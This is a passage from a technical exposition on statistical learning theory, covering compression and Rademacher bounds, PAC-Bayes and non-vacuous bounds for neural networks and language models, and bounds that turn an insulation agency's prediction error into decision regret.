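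*An Agnostic Sample Compression Scheme for Squared Loss of Near-Linear Size* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2026) also connects the fat-shattering dimension to description length, for squared loss and noisy outcomes. It proves that a small part of any sample, plus some extra bits, is enough to reconstruct a function whose average squared loss on the whole sample is within α of the lowest in the class. The stored observations and bits number at most a constant times d ln³(2/α), regardless of the sample's size, where d is the dimension at a scale proportional to α. A union bound over these short descriptions can certify the reconstructed function on the observations left out. However, the paper proves only that such a scheme exists, and its steps need not be computable.

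### Rademacher complexity

The VC and fat-shattering dimensions describe the worst set of inputs that could occur. *Rademacher complexity* instead measures how well a class can fit pure noise on inputs like the agency's own. Toss a coin for each of the n houses and write σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the function in H whose predictions agree best with the tosses. The Rademacher complexity is the average agreement over samples and tosses:

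Rₙ(H) = E[ sup_{f ∈ H} (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ].

A class with one function has complexity zero, because the tosses cancel out on average. If the class can produce any predictions between 0 and 1 on distinct houses, the best function predicts 1 at heads and 0 at tails, so the complexity is 1/2.

The coin tosses have the same role here as in the proof with two samples. They give the difference between a house's loss in one sample and its counterpart's loss in the other a random sign. The expected value of the largest amount by which test error exceeds training error is therefore at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. When predictions and outcomes lie between 0 and 1, changing a prediction changes its squared loss by at most twice as much, so the complexity of the losses is at most twice that of H. Replacing one house changes the largest gap by at most 1/n, which keeps it close to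 its expectation. Together these facts give the regression bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 4Rₙ(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Now take linear models of the form f(x) = 0.5 + w·x. Scale the inputs so that the vector x has length at most 1, and restrict the weight vector w to length at most B = 0.5, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1. The constant 0.5 contributes nothing to the complexity. For given tosses, the best w points in the direction of the sum Σσᵢxᵢ and achieves an agreement of B/n times the length of that sum. The cross terms in the squared length average to zero, so the expected squared length is at most n and the expected length at most √n. Hence

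Rₙ(H) ≤ B/√n.

With 2,000 houses this is 0.0112. The margin is four times 0.0112 plus 0.027, or 0.072, so a training error of 0.010 guarantees a test error of at most 0.082. The calculation does not use the number of inputs, so a model with 20 inputs and one with 20 million have the same bound if their weight vectors satisfy the same length limit.

### Fast rates for least squares

A statistician who fits a linear model to 2,000 houses would expect a much smaller error than these bounds suggest. Suppose f* really is a weighted sum of d inputs, and each outcome is f*(x) plus independent noise with variance σ². Write the n outcomes as one vector. Least squares projects this vector onto the d-dimensional space of predictions that weighted sums can produce. The vector of true averages already lies in this space, so the only error is the part of the noise that also lies in it. The noise has an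 expected squared length of σ² in each direction, hence σ²d in the whole space, or, per house,

expected excess error = σ²d/n.

With d = 20, σ² = 0.01 and n = 2,000, this is 0.0001, so the typical distance from f* is a hundredth of the scale. The formula is exact for the houses in the sample. On new houses the error is slightly larger, but it still rounds to 0.0001 if the inputs are normally distributed.

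This is about 700 times smaller than the margin of 0.072, but the two numbers measure different things. The margin bounds the gap between training and test error for every function in the class, and part of that gap is sampling noise. Even for a single fixed function, the average loss on 2,000 houses has a standard deviation of about 0.00045, so the agency cannot measure test error to within 0.0001, however it fits the model. Excess error compares the model with f* on the same houses, so most of the noise cancels.

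The cancellation also explains why the error shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Let f be a function in the class with excess error r. On any house, the losses of f and f* differ by (f − f*)(f + f* − 2y), which is at most 2|f − f*| in size. The variance of this difference is therefore at most 4r, so it is small when f is nearly as good as f*. With d free weights, the difference between the training errors of f and f* deviates from its expected value r by at most roughly √(rd/n). But f can have a lower training error than f* only if this deviation is at least r, which requires r to be no larger than about d/n.

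This argument works if f* belongs to the class. It also works if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, with the best function in the class replacing f*. If neither condition holds, the fast rate can disappear. Suppose a class contains only the constant predictions 0.4 and 0.6, and the average saving is 0.51. Predicting 0.6 gives a lower mean squared error, but only by 0.004, although the two predictions differ by 0.2 on every house. With a sample of n houses, we cannot reliably detect a shift in the average smaller than about 1/√n, so in the worst case the chosen constant's excess error over the better one is of that order. Allowing all constants between 0.4 and 0.6 restores the fast rate. Very rich classes have slower rates even when they are convex and contain f*. For slope-limited functions of age, the excess error shrinks as n^(−2/3).

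Noise-free labels do not guarantee a fast rate if the class does not contain the function that produces them. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied yes-or-no labels that are a fixed function of the input, where that function may lie outside the class. If there is no limit on how many inputs two functions in the class can disagree on, the learner may still need order 1/ε² examples. If any two functions disagree on at most K inputs, order 1/ε examples are enough for a given class. Ben-David and colleagues proved that this number grows at most as the cube root of K, apart from logarithmic factors. The earlier bound was proportional to K.

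Least squares is therefore accurate if its assumptions hold, but σ²d/n does not prove that a fitted model is accurate. If savings depend nonlinearly on floor area and the best weighted sum has an excess error of 0.002, the fitted model's excess error will be near 0.0021, and more houses will not bring it below 0.002. Its test error may still be 0.010, because lower noise can offset the worse fit. For the agency with 200 houses, the formula gives an excess error of 0.001, which would make an excellent model, but the agency cannot prove from those houses that its model is that good.

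### Combining three models

So far the learner has always returned one function from H. In *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (2026) showed that this restriction can reduce accuracy. They assume no noise, meaning that some function in the class always matches every outcome in the training data exactly. An *interpolator* is any procedure that returns such a function. They measure error by the *cutoff loss*, the probability that a prediction misses by more than γ. With γ = 0.1, this would be the share of houses whose prediction is off by more than a tenth of the scale.

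One method trains an interpolator on each of three independent samples and, for each new house, returns the median of the three predictions. Its expected cutoff loss is at most a constant times d/n, where d is another measure of capacity, the *γ-graph dimension*. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every combination of matching some reference function and missing it by more than γ. On the order of d/ε examples are therefore enough for the median to reach an expected loss of ε. But for some classes, any learner that returns a single function from the class needs on the order of (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples.

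The median helps because it can be wrong by more than γ only if at least two of the three predictions are. Suppose an interpolator trained on a random sample fails on a given house with probability p. Each pair of interpolators then fails together with probability p², and there are three pairs, so the median fails with probability at most 3p². If p is 0.01, this is 0.0003. On houses where p is above a third, 3p² is larger than p, so the bound shows no improvement over a single interpolator, but Høgsgaard and colleagues show that such houses are rare enough.

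The advantage is only logarithmic, and it is proved on specially constructed classes. With the constants in the theorem, the lower bound for single functions applies only when ε is below about 0.6 percent. Combining more models also doesn't always help. Høgsgaard and colleagues construct a class in which every function is 0 on a finite set of inputs and takes its own unique value above γ everywhere else. Any finite number of these functions predict 0 on only finitely many inputs, so if all the outcomes are 0, the functions and their median or mean are wrong on most of the inputs that matter. Yet the class is easy to learn. A learner can predict 0 everywhere, which no function in the class does, until a nonzero outcome appears, and then return the one function with that value.

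None of this applies directly to the agency. Its outcomes are noisy, and a model that matched them exactly would reproduce the noise.

### No free lunch

All the bounds so far depend on a class chosen in advance. The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that every learner needs some such restriction. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a version for yes-or-no labels. For any learning algorithm and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution for which some function makes no errors, but with probability at least 1/7 over the sample, the algorithm returns a function that errs on more than 1/8 of new cases.

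If the agency recorded 20 yes-or-no facts about each house, there would be 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the theorem would apply to any sample of up to 524,287 houses.

The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs and every possible labelling of them. A sample of m cases leaves at least half of these inputs unseen. Averaged over all labellings, the algorithm is wrong on an unseen input half the time, whatever it predicts, so its average error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one labelling therefore gives it an expected error of at least 1/4. If the error under that labelling exceeds 1/8 with probability q, its expectation is at most q + (1 − q)/8, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. For this bound to be at least 1/4, q must be at least 1/7.

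The same conclusion holds for squared loss, with different numbers. If unseen outcomes are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction is 0.5, which has an expected loss of 1/4. For some labelling, the learner's expected squared error is therefore at least 1/8, while the right function has an error of zero.

### What the theory justifies about induction

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that we cannot show, without circular reasoning, that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni treat this problem of induction as a question about the reliability of methods, and they find part of an answer in statistical learning theory. If a class of rules has finite VC dimension, then choosing the rule with the lowest training error will, with enough data, give an error close to that of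 the best rule in the class, whatever the distribution. They stress that this result does not depend on simplicity in the everyday sense, since a single number specifies a sine wave but the class of sine waves has infinite VC dimension. Reviewing the book, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008) welcomed it as an introduction that relates machine learning to the philosophy of induction.

The computer scientist David Wolpert drew a much more sceptical conclusion from the original no-free-lunch results of the 1990s: all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this claim with someone who predicts each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories. Every method of prediction makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in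 another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average gives every history the same weight. That amounts to assuming that past mornings carry no information about future ones, which rules out learning, and Wolpert gives no good reason to accept that assumption. They do accept the weaker conclusion that no algorithm that takes only data as its input does well in every situation where some other algorithm does well. The equivalence also need not hold for other losses. Under squared loss and the same equal weighting, always predicting 0.5 does better than guessing 0 or 1.

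But many standard methods take a hypothesis class as a second input. Choosing the function with the lowest training error, for example, is defined only once a class is given, and its guarantee is relative to that class. For any class of finite VC dimension, this method comes close to the best function in the class, whereas choosing the function with the *highest* training error does not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that, in this sense, learning theory does justify one method over another. Their argument is a reply to Wolpert, but it also limits what Harman and Kulkarni can claim, because coming close to the best function in a class is of little use if that function is poor. Sterkenburg later made the more general point that no class has an absolute justification, one that holds in every situation.

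The choice of a class needs its own justification, which will usually rest on earlier inductions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that this could lead to an endless regress. They still think that justifying the choice this way is closer to real inquiry, where people defend particular assumptions about particular subjects rather than a general principle that nature is uniform.

The agency's position is somewhat better than this suggests, because the bound on test error holds for any class fixed in advance, good or bad. If the class is a poor choice, the training error will usually be high, and so will the bound. Suppose the savings were coin tosses between 0 and 1, unrelated to the records. The probability that at least one function in the 20-bit class had a training error of 0.010 on 2,000 houses would be below 1 in 10⁹⁰. So if the agency finds such a function, it has strong evidence that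 its class suits these houses, without having assumed so beforehand. It still has to assume that new houses come from the same distribution as the old ones, and Hume's problem applies to that assumption.

Low training error is this strong as evidence only because a 20-bit class is far too small to fit random outcomes. A neural network with more weights than there are houses can often fit any outcomes, so by this argument its low training error is no evidence of accuracy on new houses.

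## Bounds for neural networks with more parameters than data

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, and training adjusts the weights on the connections between them. A network with a million weights would have 500 for each of the agency's 2,000 houses. If we consider only the capacity of such a network, its low training error is no evidence that it is accurate, yet large networks often predict new cases well.

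### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard image classifiers on images whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was no better than chance. When trained on the true labels, the same networks had low training error and low test error.

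Only the labels differed between the two cases. A margin that depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample size is therefore the same in both, and it has to cover the gap between training and test error that occurs with random labels. With ten equally common classes, that gap is 90 percentage points, so the margin is useless for the network with true labels too. Regression has the same problem. A class that can match any outcomes between 0 and 1 has a Rademacher complexity of 1/2, which makes the margin in the regression bound 2, although the error cannot exceed 1. Such a bound is *vacuous*, meaning it is no better than what we know without data.

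*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the puzzle remains even if training only reaches a small, simple part of the class. In a simple class, training error and test error are close for every function, so the high test error on random labels would have to come with a high training error, but the training error is low. Regularisation, which means using techniques such as penalising large weights to discourage overfitting, does not solve the puzzle either. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that it can improve test error but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap. A useful bound therefore has to give different margins to different functions in the same class.

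### The dispute over uniform convergence

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that uniform convergence can fail even for the smallest class that makes sense, the set of functions that the training procedure returns on typical samples.

A simplified version of their linear example shows how. Each input has a signal part, which points one way for one label and the opposite way for the other, and a noise part with far more dimensions than there are training cases. The learned weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. On a new case, the signal adds, say, +1 to the score for the right answer. The noise adds almost nothing, because independent random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the test error is close to zero. On a training case, the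 noise adds a further +8, because the weight vector includes that same noise. Reversing the noise part of every training case, while keeping the signals and labels, changes each score to 1 − 8 = −7, and the classifier gets every case wrong.

Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed sample was as likely as the original. So for almost any sample, the procedure could have returned the function it would have learned from the reversed version, which has a test error near zero but is wrong on every point in the original sample. A margin that covers the difference between training and test error for every such function must be close to 1, even though all of these functions are accurate. Nagarajan and Kolter reported the same effect in a neural network that learned to separate points on two concentric spheres. They also found that published bounds could grow with training set size while the test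 error fell. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) treats uniform convergence as the more fundamental weakness behind this behaviour.

The example does not rule out a one-sided bound, because the reversed sample makes the training error too high, and the agency only needs protection against a training error that is too low. This distinction is of limited help, however, because the standard proofs, whether they use Hoeffding's inequality or random signs, give the same margin in both directions.

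A more useful reply is to apply uniform convergence to a different function. Deleting the noise part of the weight vector leaves a classifier that gives the same answer as the original on nearly all new cases and is simple enough for an ordinary bound. Adding an upper bound on how often the two classifiers disagree then gives a bound for the original.

### Compression bounds

The union bound for a finite class of k functions gives each function an equal share, δ/k, of the total failure probability δ. The shares can be unequal, as long as the agency fixes them before seeing the data and they add up to at most δ. A function with the share δ·P(f) then has a margin of √((ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

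One way to set the shares is to write each function as a string of C bits and let P(f) be 2^(−C). These values add up to at most 1 if no string is the beginning of another. Stating the length of each string first ensures this, at a cost of about 2 ln C in the numerator. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function that has a description then satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

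Suppose the agency downloads a public network trained on other data and adapts it to houses with a change that takes 100 bits to describe. The network adds nothing to the description because it existed before the agency looked at its data. With 2,000 houses and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 69.3 + 9.2 + 3.0 = 81.5 and the margin is 0.143, so a training error of 0.010 gives a bound of 0.153. If the agency instead had to write out a million weights at 16 bits each, the margin would be about 53.

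Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a sharper version for low training errors. Its bound on L(f) is the largest p for which

L̂ ln(L̂/p) + (1 − L̂) ln((1 − L̂)/(1 − p)) ≤ (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

For the agency's 100-bit change, this gives 0.071 instead of 0.153. Even without data, the agency knows that always predicting 0.5 has a squared error of at most 0.25. At a training error of 0.010, the simpler formula guarantees an error below 0.25 only if the description is shorter than about 310 bits, or 39 characters of text.

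Compression bounds distinguish between true and random labels in the random-label experiment. Fewer than 2^C functions have descriptions shorter than C bits, and each produces one labelling of the n training images. Reproducing a typical random labelling with ten classes therefore takes a description of about n log₂ 10 bits, and the margin is at least √(ln(10)/2), or 1.07, for any n. A network that fits true labels may have a much shorter description, but the margin shrinks only if someone finds that description.

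### PAC-Bayes bounds

A PAC-Bayes bound extends the idea from single functions to distributions over functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q satisfies

E_{f∼Q}[L(f)] ≤ E_{f∼Q}[L̂(f)] + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

P is the *prior*, a distribution over functions that the agency fixes before it sees the data. Q is the *posterior*, a distribution that the agency can choose in any way after seeing the data. Despite the names, the prior does not have to express anyone's beliefs, and the posterior does not have to follow from Bayes's rule. The bound still holds if the prior is badly chosen, but it will be loose.

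The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, KL(Q‖P), is the average of ln(Q(f)/P(f)) over functions drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on functions that have low probability under P. If Q puts all its weight on one function from a list, the divergence is ln(1/P(f)), and the result is essentially the compression bound. The remaining logarithm, about 7.5 for the agency, allows the bound to hold for every Q at once.

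For neural networks, P and Q often add independent normal noise with standard deviation s to each weight. P is centred on the starting weights w₀ and Q on the trained weights w, which gives

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2s²).

The number of weights does not appear in this formula. If training moves each of a million weights by 0.001 and s is 0.1, the divergence is 50, equivalent to a 72-bit description. With the agency's 2,000 houses, the margin is 0.12. A larger s reduces the divergence further, but the network must then predict well with that much noise in every weight, which it often cannot do. *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 reduced the accuracy of an image classifier to 67 percent. The bound also covers only the randomised network, which draws new weights for each prediction, and not the network with weights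 w that the agency would probably prefer to use.

The divergence depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction the same but can greatly increase the divergence. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, searched for the scaling that gives the smallest divergence. This typically reduced the divergence by a factor of four and roughly halved the bound, making some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

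Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more parameters than data in 2017. According to a comparison by Göring and colleagues, the 2017 bound on MNIST, which has 60,000 handwritten digits for training, was about 17 percent, while the test error was about 2.5 percent. By 2021, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a bound of about 2.3 percent with a test error of 1.4 percent. Both results cover randomised networks.

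The prior matters most when data are scarce. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) bounded the error of a prompt that tells a language model to detect hate speech. Their prior was the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. When that model had first read a sentence about the task, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" had a divergence equivalent to 25 bits. With at most 160 examples, the test error was 0.112 and the bound was 0.468, only slightly better than the 0.5 guaranteed by tossing a coin. Without the sentence about the task, the best bound was 0.882. A longer prompt, chosen for accuracy alone, had a test error of 0.141, but its divergence was equivalent to 120 bits and its bound was vacuous.

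### Language models after reinforcement learning

With far more data, compression bounds are now non-vacuous for some large language models. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started from Qwen3.5-4B, a public model with four billion weights. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes answers, a program checks them, and training shifts the weights towards answers that pass. They used this method for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million questions for each.

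A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers behind these choices as part of the input. This makes the answer a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the weights, so the usual argument applies. Generating 64 answers to each sampled question kept the additional error small.

The description only has to cover the change to the public model, but even that was too long with a standard adapter, which limits the change to products of small matrices, and the resulting bounds were vacuous. Zhu and colleagues used a model with such an adapter to teach a much more restricted student, which had 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, 3,984 in total. The student generated its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each word towards the teacher's. They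 then rounded every adjustable number to one of five values. The resulting descriptions were between 3,426 and 7,987 bits long, less than a kilobyte.

For mathematics, with a 7,726-bit description and 456,285 questions, the formula gives a margin of 8.6 percentage points. Another 2.2 points are added because Zhu and colleagues measured the student's accuracy on a sample of 4,096 questions. Across the four tasks, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The guarantee covers only the student with rounded numbers, not the teacher. The student retained 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy.

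The proof also assumes that the original model does not depend on the questions. Some of the question collections were public well before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, so its developers may have trained it on them. If they did, neither the bound nor a held-out test with the same questions is valid.

### Certifying an unmodified network

If two classifiers give the same answer on a case, they are either both right or both wrong. A network's error rate is therefore at most the error rate of a simpler *surrogate* plus the share of cases on which the two disagree. Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but no labels. Bazinet and colleagues use this to bound the error of unmodified networks, without rounding or added noise.

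On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network had a test error of 5.8 percent. A surrogate with a short description gave the network a bound of 35 percent, including about 20 percentage points for the surrogate's own error. A randomised surrogate with a PAC-Bayes bound gave 28 percent. The best bound, 17.4 percent, came from a surrogate that learned from a random part of the data, so that the rest could be its held-out set. Bazinet and colleagues had set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. Testing the network directly on these images, using their labels, would have given a bound of about 6.5 percent at the same 99 percent confidence level.

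They also prove a version for real-valued losses that change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the prediction. They tested it on models that classify product reviews as positive or negative, using the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, and had a maximum of 0.18 here. The test loss was 0.012 and the bound 0.059 for DistilBERT, compared with 0.010 and 0.152 for GPT-2. Their theorem for other bounded losses needs labelled data, which one could use to test the network directly. They leave regression to future work.

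For squared loss, the triangle inequality for root mean squared differences provides the missing step. For any two models f and h,

√L(f) ≤ √L(h) + √( E[(f(x) − h(x))²] ).

This lets the agency extend its held-out bound of 0.0155 to a model it later refits on all 10,000 houses. If it has records of many houses it has not yet insulated, it can compare the old and new models on those. If their root mean squared difference is 0.02, the new model's test error is at most (√0.0155 + 0.02)², or about 0.021. This requires that the uninsulated houses come from the same distribution and that there are enough of them to make sampling error in the difference negligible.

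Göring and colleagues use a surrogate that needs no training of its own. It classifies each image by a vote among the labels of the training images that the network represents most similarly in its last hidden layer. The bound adds up the surrogate's error, the disagreement between the surrogate and the network, and the disagreement between networks trained with and without a fifth of the data. For an unmodified network with a test error of 4.3 percent on CIFAR-10, the bound was 12.4 percent.

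### Explanation or certificate

Such bounds can help explain why a network generalises, which a held-out test cannot. Zhu and colleagues show that less than a kilobyte can hold most of what reinforcement learning added to a model with four billion weights. This makes it plausible that the teacher also learned something simple, although its weights may encode much more.

Göring and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a training penalty for representing images of the same class similarly. The networks still fitted almost all of their training images, but their test accuracy and the accuracy of the neighbours' vote both collapsed. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between the bound and the test error, though the penalty may also have changed other properties of the networks.

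These bounds give looser guarantees than held-out data does. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) give a bound for two language models that depends on how many internal features the models use. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality to the finished models on held-out data would give a tighter bound, but they reject this approach because it offers no insight into the models' structure.

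The same is true of the reinforcement-learning results. The teacher and the student each trained for 200 steps on 64 questions at a time, so together they used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics questions. Even if Zhu and colleagues had used different questions for each of the three learning rates they tried, more than 80 percent would have been left over. By another theorem in the same paper, testing the student on 4,096 of those questions, with 64 answers to each, would give a margin of 2.4 points instead of almost 11. The teacher could be tested the same way without being compressed.

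For an agency with only 200 houses, holding out half of them still gives a tighter bound than even the sharper compression formula. For a model with a 25-bit description and a training error of 0.010, the formula gives a bound of 0.17, compared with about 0.10 from the holdout.

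## From prediction error to regret when the data show every option's outcome

The held-out test gives an upper bound of 0.0155 on the model's squared error, but the agency also needs a bound on what it loses by using the model to choose houses. That bound is easiest to derive when decisions do not affect which cases come up later and past data show what every option would have yielded. The agency's problem is of this kind. A house left alone saves nothing, and the records show how much insulated houses saved. The error bound applies to the houses awaiting a decision if they come from the same distribution as those in the records.

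### A single threshold

A house adds to regret only if 0.30 lies between f(x) and f*(x), and the amount it adds, |f*(x) − 0.30|, is then at most |f(x) − f*(x)|. On average, therefore,

regret ≤ E|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ √( E[(f(x) − f*(x))²] ) ≤ √0.0155 ≈ 0.125.

The middle inequality holds because a mean never exceeds the root mean square, and the last holds because excess error is no larger than test error.

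The agency could insulate every house without any model and have a regret of at most 0.30. The bound of 0.125 is an improvement, but it is still over 40 percent of the cost of insulation. No smaller bound follows from the squared error alone. If every house had a true average saving of 0.177 and the model predicted 0.301 for all of them, the excess error would be 0.0154, and the agency would insulate every house and lose 0.123 on each. If the agency also knew that noise accounts for at least 0.008 of the test error, the bound would fall to √0.0075, or 0.087.

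The bound fails on at most 5 percent of samples. Regret on those samples could reach 0.70, so expected regret over all samples is at most about 0.16. At δ = 0.001, the bound on test error is 0.0206 and expected regret is at most 0.144.

The same argument works for classification. Let η(x) be the probability that the answer is yes given x, and let a classifier answer yes when its estimate η̂(x) is at least 1/2. As Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) note in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, the classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one by at most 2E|η̂(x) − η(x)|. The factor of 2 arises because choosing the less likely answer moves the chance of error from below 1/2 to the same distance above it. If η(x) is 0.6, answering no raises that chance from 0.4 to 0.6, an increase of 0.2, which is twice the distance from η(x) to 1/2.

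### Several options

Suppose the agency also recommends one of three electricity tariffs to each household. It can use a household's smart-meter record to compute what the household would have saved under each tariff, if the tariff does not change how much electricity people use. One model per tariff predicts the saving, again between 0 and 1, and the agency recommends the tariff with the highest predicted saving.

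For a given household, let a be the tariff with the highest true average saving and b the one the agency recommends. Write fₐ for the prediction and fₐ* for the true average. The regret is

fₐ* − f_b* = (fₐ* − fₐ) + (fₐ − f_b) + (f_b − f_b*).

The middle bracket is never positive, because b has the highest prediction. The regret is therefore at most the error at the best option plus the error at the chosen one.

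Which tariffs these are varies between households, so the average error of any single model does not bound their errors directly. But the sum of two errors is at most √2 times the root of the sum of their squares, and adding the squared errors of the remaining options can only increase that sum. Averaged over households, with K options and the same bound of 0.0155 for each,

regret ≤ √( 2K × 0.0155 ),

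which is about 0.30 for three tariffs. If each of the three bounds holds with probability 0.95, all of them hold together with probability at least 0.85. Restoring 0.95 requires δ/3 for each model and raises the result to 0.32.

Suppose that for every household the models underestimate the best tariff by 0.152, overestimate another by the same amount, and are exactly right about the third. If the errors fall equally often on each pair of tariffs, each model's excess error is 0.0155. The chosen tariff can then be worse than the best by the full 0.30.

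The bound grows with √K, where K is the number of options, and at 33 options it exceeds 1, the full range of the scale. It also requires a separate error bound for each option. The guarantee is weaker if the errors are small only on average across options.

### Errors that change no decision

In the worst cases behind these bounds, every error falls where it causes the most regret. But a house with a true average saving of 0.80 causes no regret unless the model underestimates that saving by at least 0.50. The regret that a given squared error can cause therefore depends on how many houses have true average savings close to the threshold.

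Audibert and Tsybakov describe this with a *margin condition*. For the agency's threshold it requires constants C and α ≥ 0 such that

P( 0 < |f*(x) − 0.30| ≤ t ) ≤ C·tᵅ for every t > 0.

The condition excludes nothing when α = 0. A larger α means fewer houses lie near the threshold. If true average savings have a bounded density around 0.30, the condition holds with α = 1.

Suppose true average savings are uniform between 0 and 1. Choosing wrongly for a house at distance u from the threshold requires a squared error of at least u² and causes a regret of u. For a given squared error, regret is therefore largest when the wrong choices are for the houses nearest the threshold. If the model chooses wrongly for every house within t of the threshold, with predictions off by just enough to change the decision, its excess error is 2t³/3 and its regret is t². An excess error of 0.0155 corresponds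 to t = 0.285 and a regret of 0.081.

| Excess error | Regret bound for any distribution | Regret bound for uniform true savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0155 | 0.125 | 0.081 |
| 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.021 |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

In general, Audibert and Tsybakov bound regret by a constant times the excess error raised to the power (1 + α)/(2 + α). The power is 1/2 without a margin condition, 2/3 for α = 1, and close to 1 when α is very large. Limiting the error at every house gives a stronger bound. If no prediction is off by more than e, decisions can be wrong only for houses within e of the threshold, and regret is at most C·e^(1+α).

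This also affects how fast regret falls with more data. Audibert and Tsybakov assume that, at almost every x, the probability of an error of size u or more is at most of order exp(−c·aₙ·u²), where c is a constant and aₙ grows with the sample. For many models with a fixed number of weights, aₙ is proportional to n. They divide the cases into bands around the threshold, each twice as far out as the one before. In the innermost band, of width 1/√aₙ, both the loss from a wrong choice and the share of cases are small. Further out, the possible loss doubles from band to band, but the probability of a wrong choice falls much faster. Total regret is of order aₙ^(−(1+α)/2), so for α = 1 and aₙ = n it shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

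Their paper refuted the conjectures that no classifier's excess error rate could fall faster than 1/n and that estimating η first was generally slower than searching directly for the classifier with the fewest training errors. If no cases lie within some distance of the threshold, the excess error rate can fall exponentially with n. Such cases are special because a smooth f* that crosses the threshold must also take the values around it, so some houses will lie there unless the population has a gap at that point. In their smooth setting, rates faster than 1/n are impossible if η crosses 1/2 inside a region where the density of cases is bounded away from zero.

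The agency cannot check the margin condition directly, because it does not know f*. It does know its own predictions, and a similar bound follows from those. Take any distance m. If a prediction is at least m from 0.30 and the decision costs r in regret, the model's error at that house is at least m + r. Since (m + r)² is at least 4mr, r is at most the squared error divided by 4m. For a prediction closer than m, r is at most the error itself, which never exceeds m plus the squared error divided by 4m. With q for the share of predictions within m of the threshold,

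regret ≤ m·q + (excess error)/(4m).

If 10 percent of predictions lie within 0.10 of the threshold, this gives 0.010 + 0.039 = 0.049, well below 0.125. Estimating q requires only the houses' inputs, not their outcomes, so the agency can use every house on its waiting list.

### Decisions with predicted costs

Many decisions consist of several linked choices. A delivery firm predicts the travel time on every street to find the fastest route, and an agency with a fixed budget chooses a set of houses. Such a decision can be written as a list of numbers w, such as 1 for each street on the route and 0 for the others. The list must belong to a known *feasible set* S, and the decision's cost is the sum of the entries of w, each multiplied by its own unknown cost. Practitioners usually predict these unknown costs and then run an optimisation program on the predictions, which is called *predict-then-optimise*.

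Let c be the vector of true average costs for a case, ĉ the prediction, and w and ŵ the decisions with the lowest cost under c and ĉ. The regret is

c·ŵ − c·w = (c − ĉ)·(ŵ − w) + ĉ·(ŵ − w).

The term with ĉ alone is never positive, because ŵ has the lowest predicted cost. The other term is at most the length of c − ĉ times the length of ŵ − w. Writing D for the *diameter* of S, the greatest distance between two feasible decisions, and averaging over cases gives

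regret ≤ D × E‖c − ĉ‖ ≤ D × √( E‖c − ĉ‖² ).

*Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) states this bound with 2B in place of D, where B is the length of the longest feasible decision. The earlier bounds are special cases of the version with D. For one threshold, w runs from 0 to 1 and D is 1. For three tariffs, D is √2 and the squared length of the error is at most 3 × 0.0155, which again gives 0.30.

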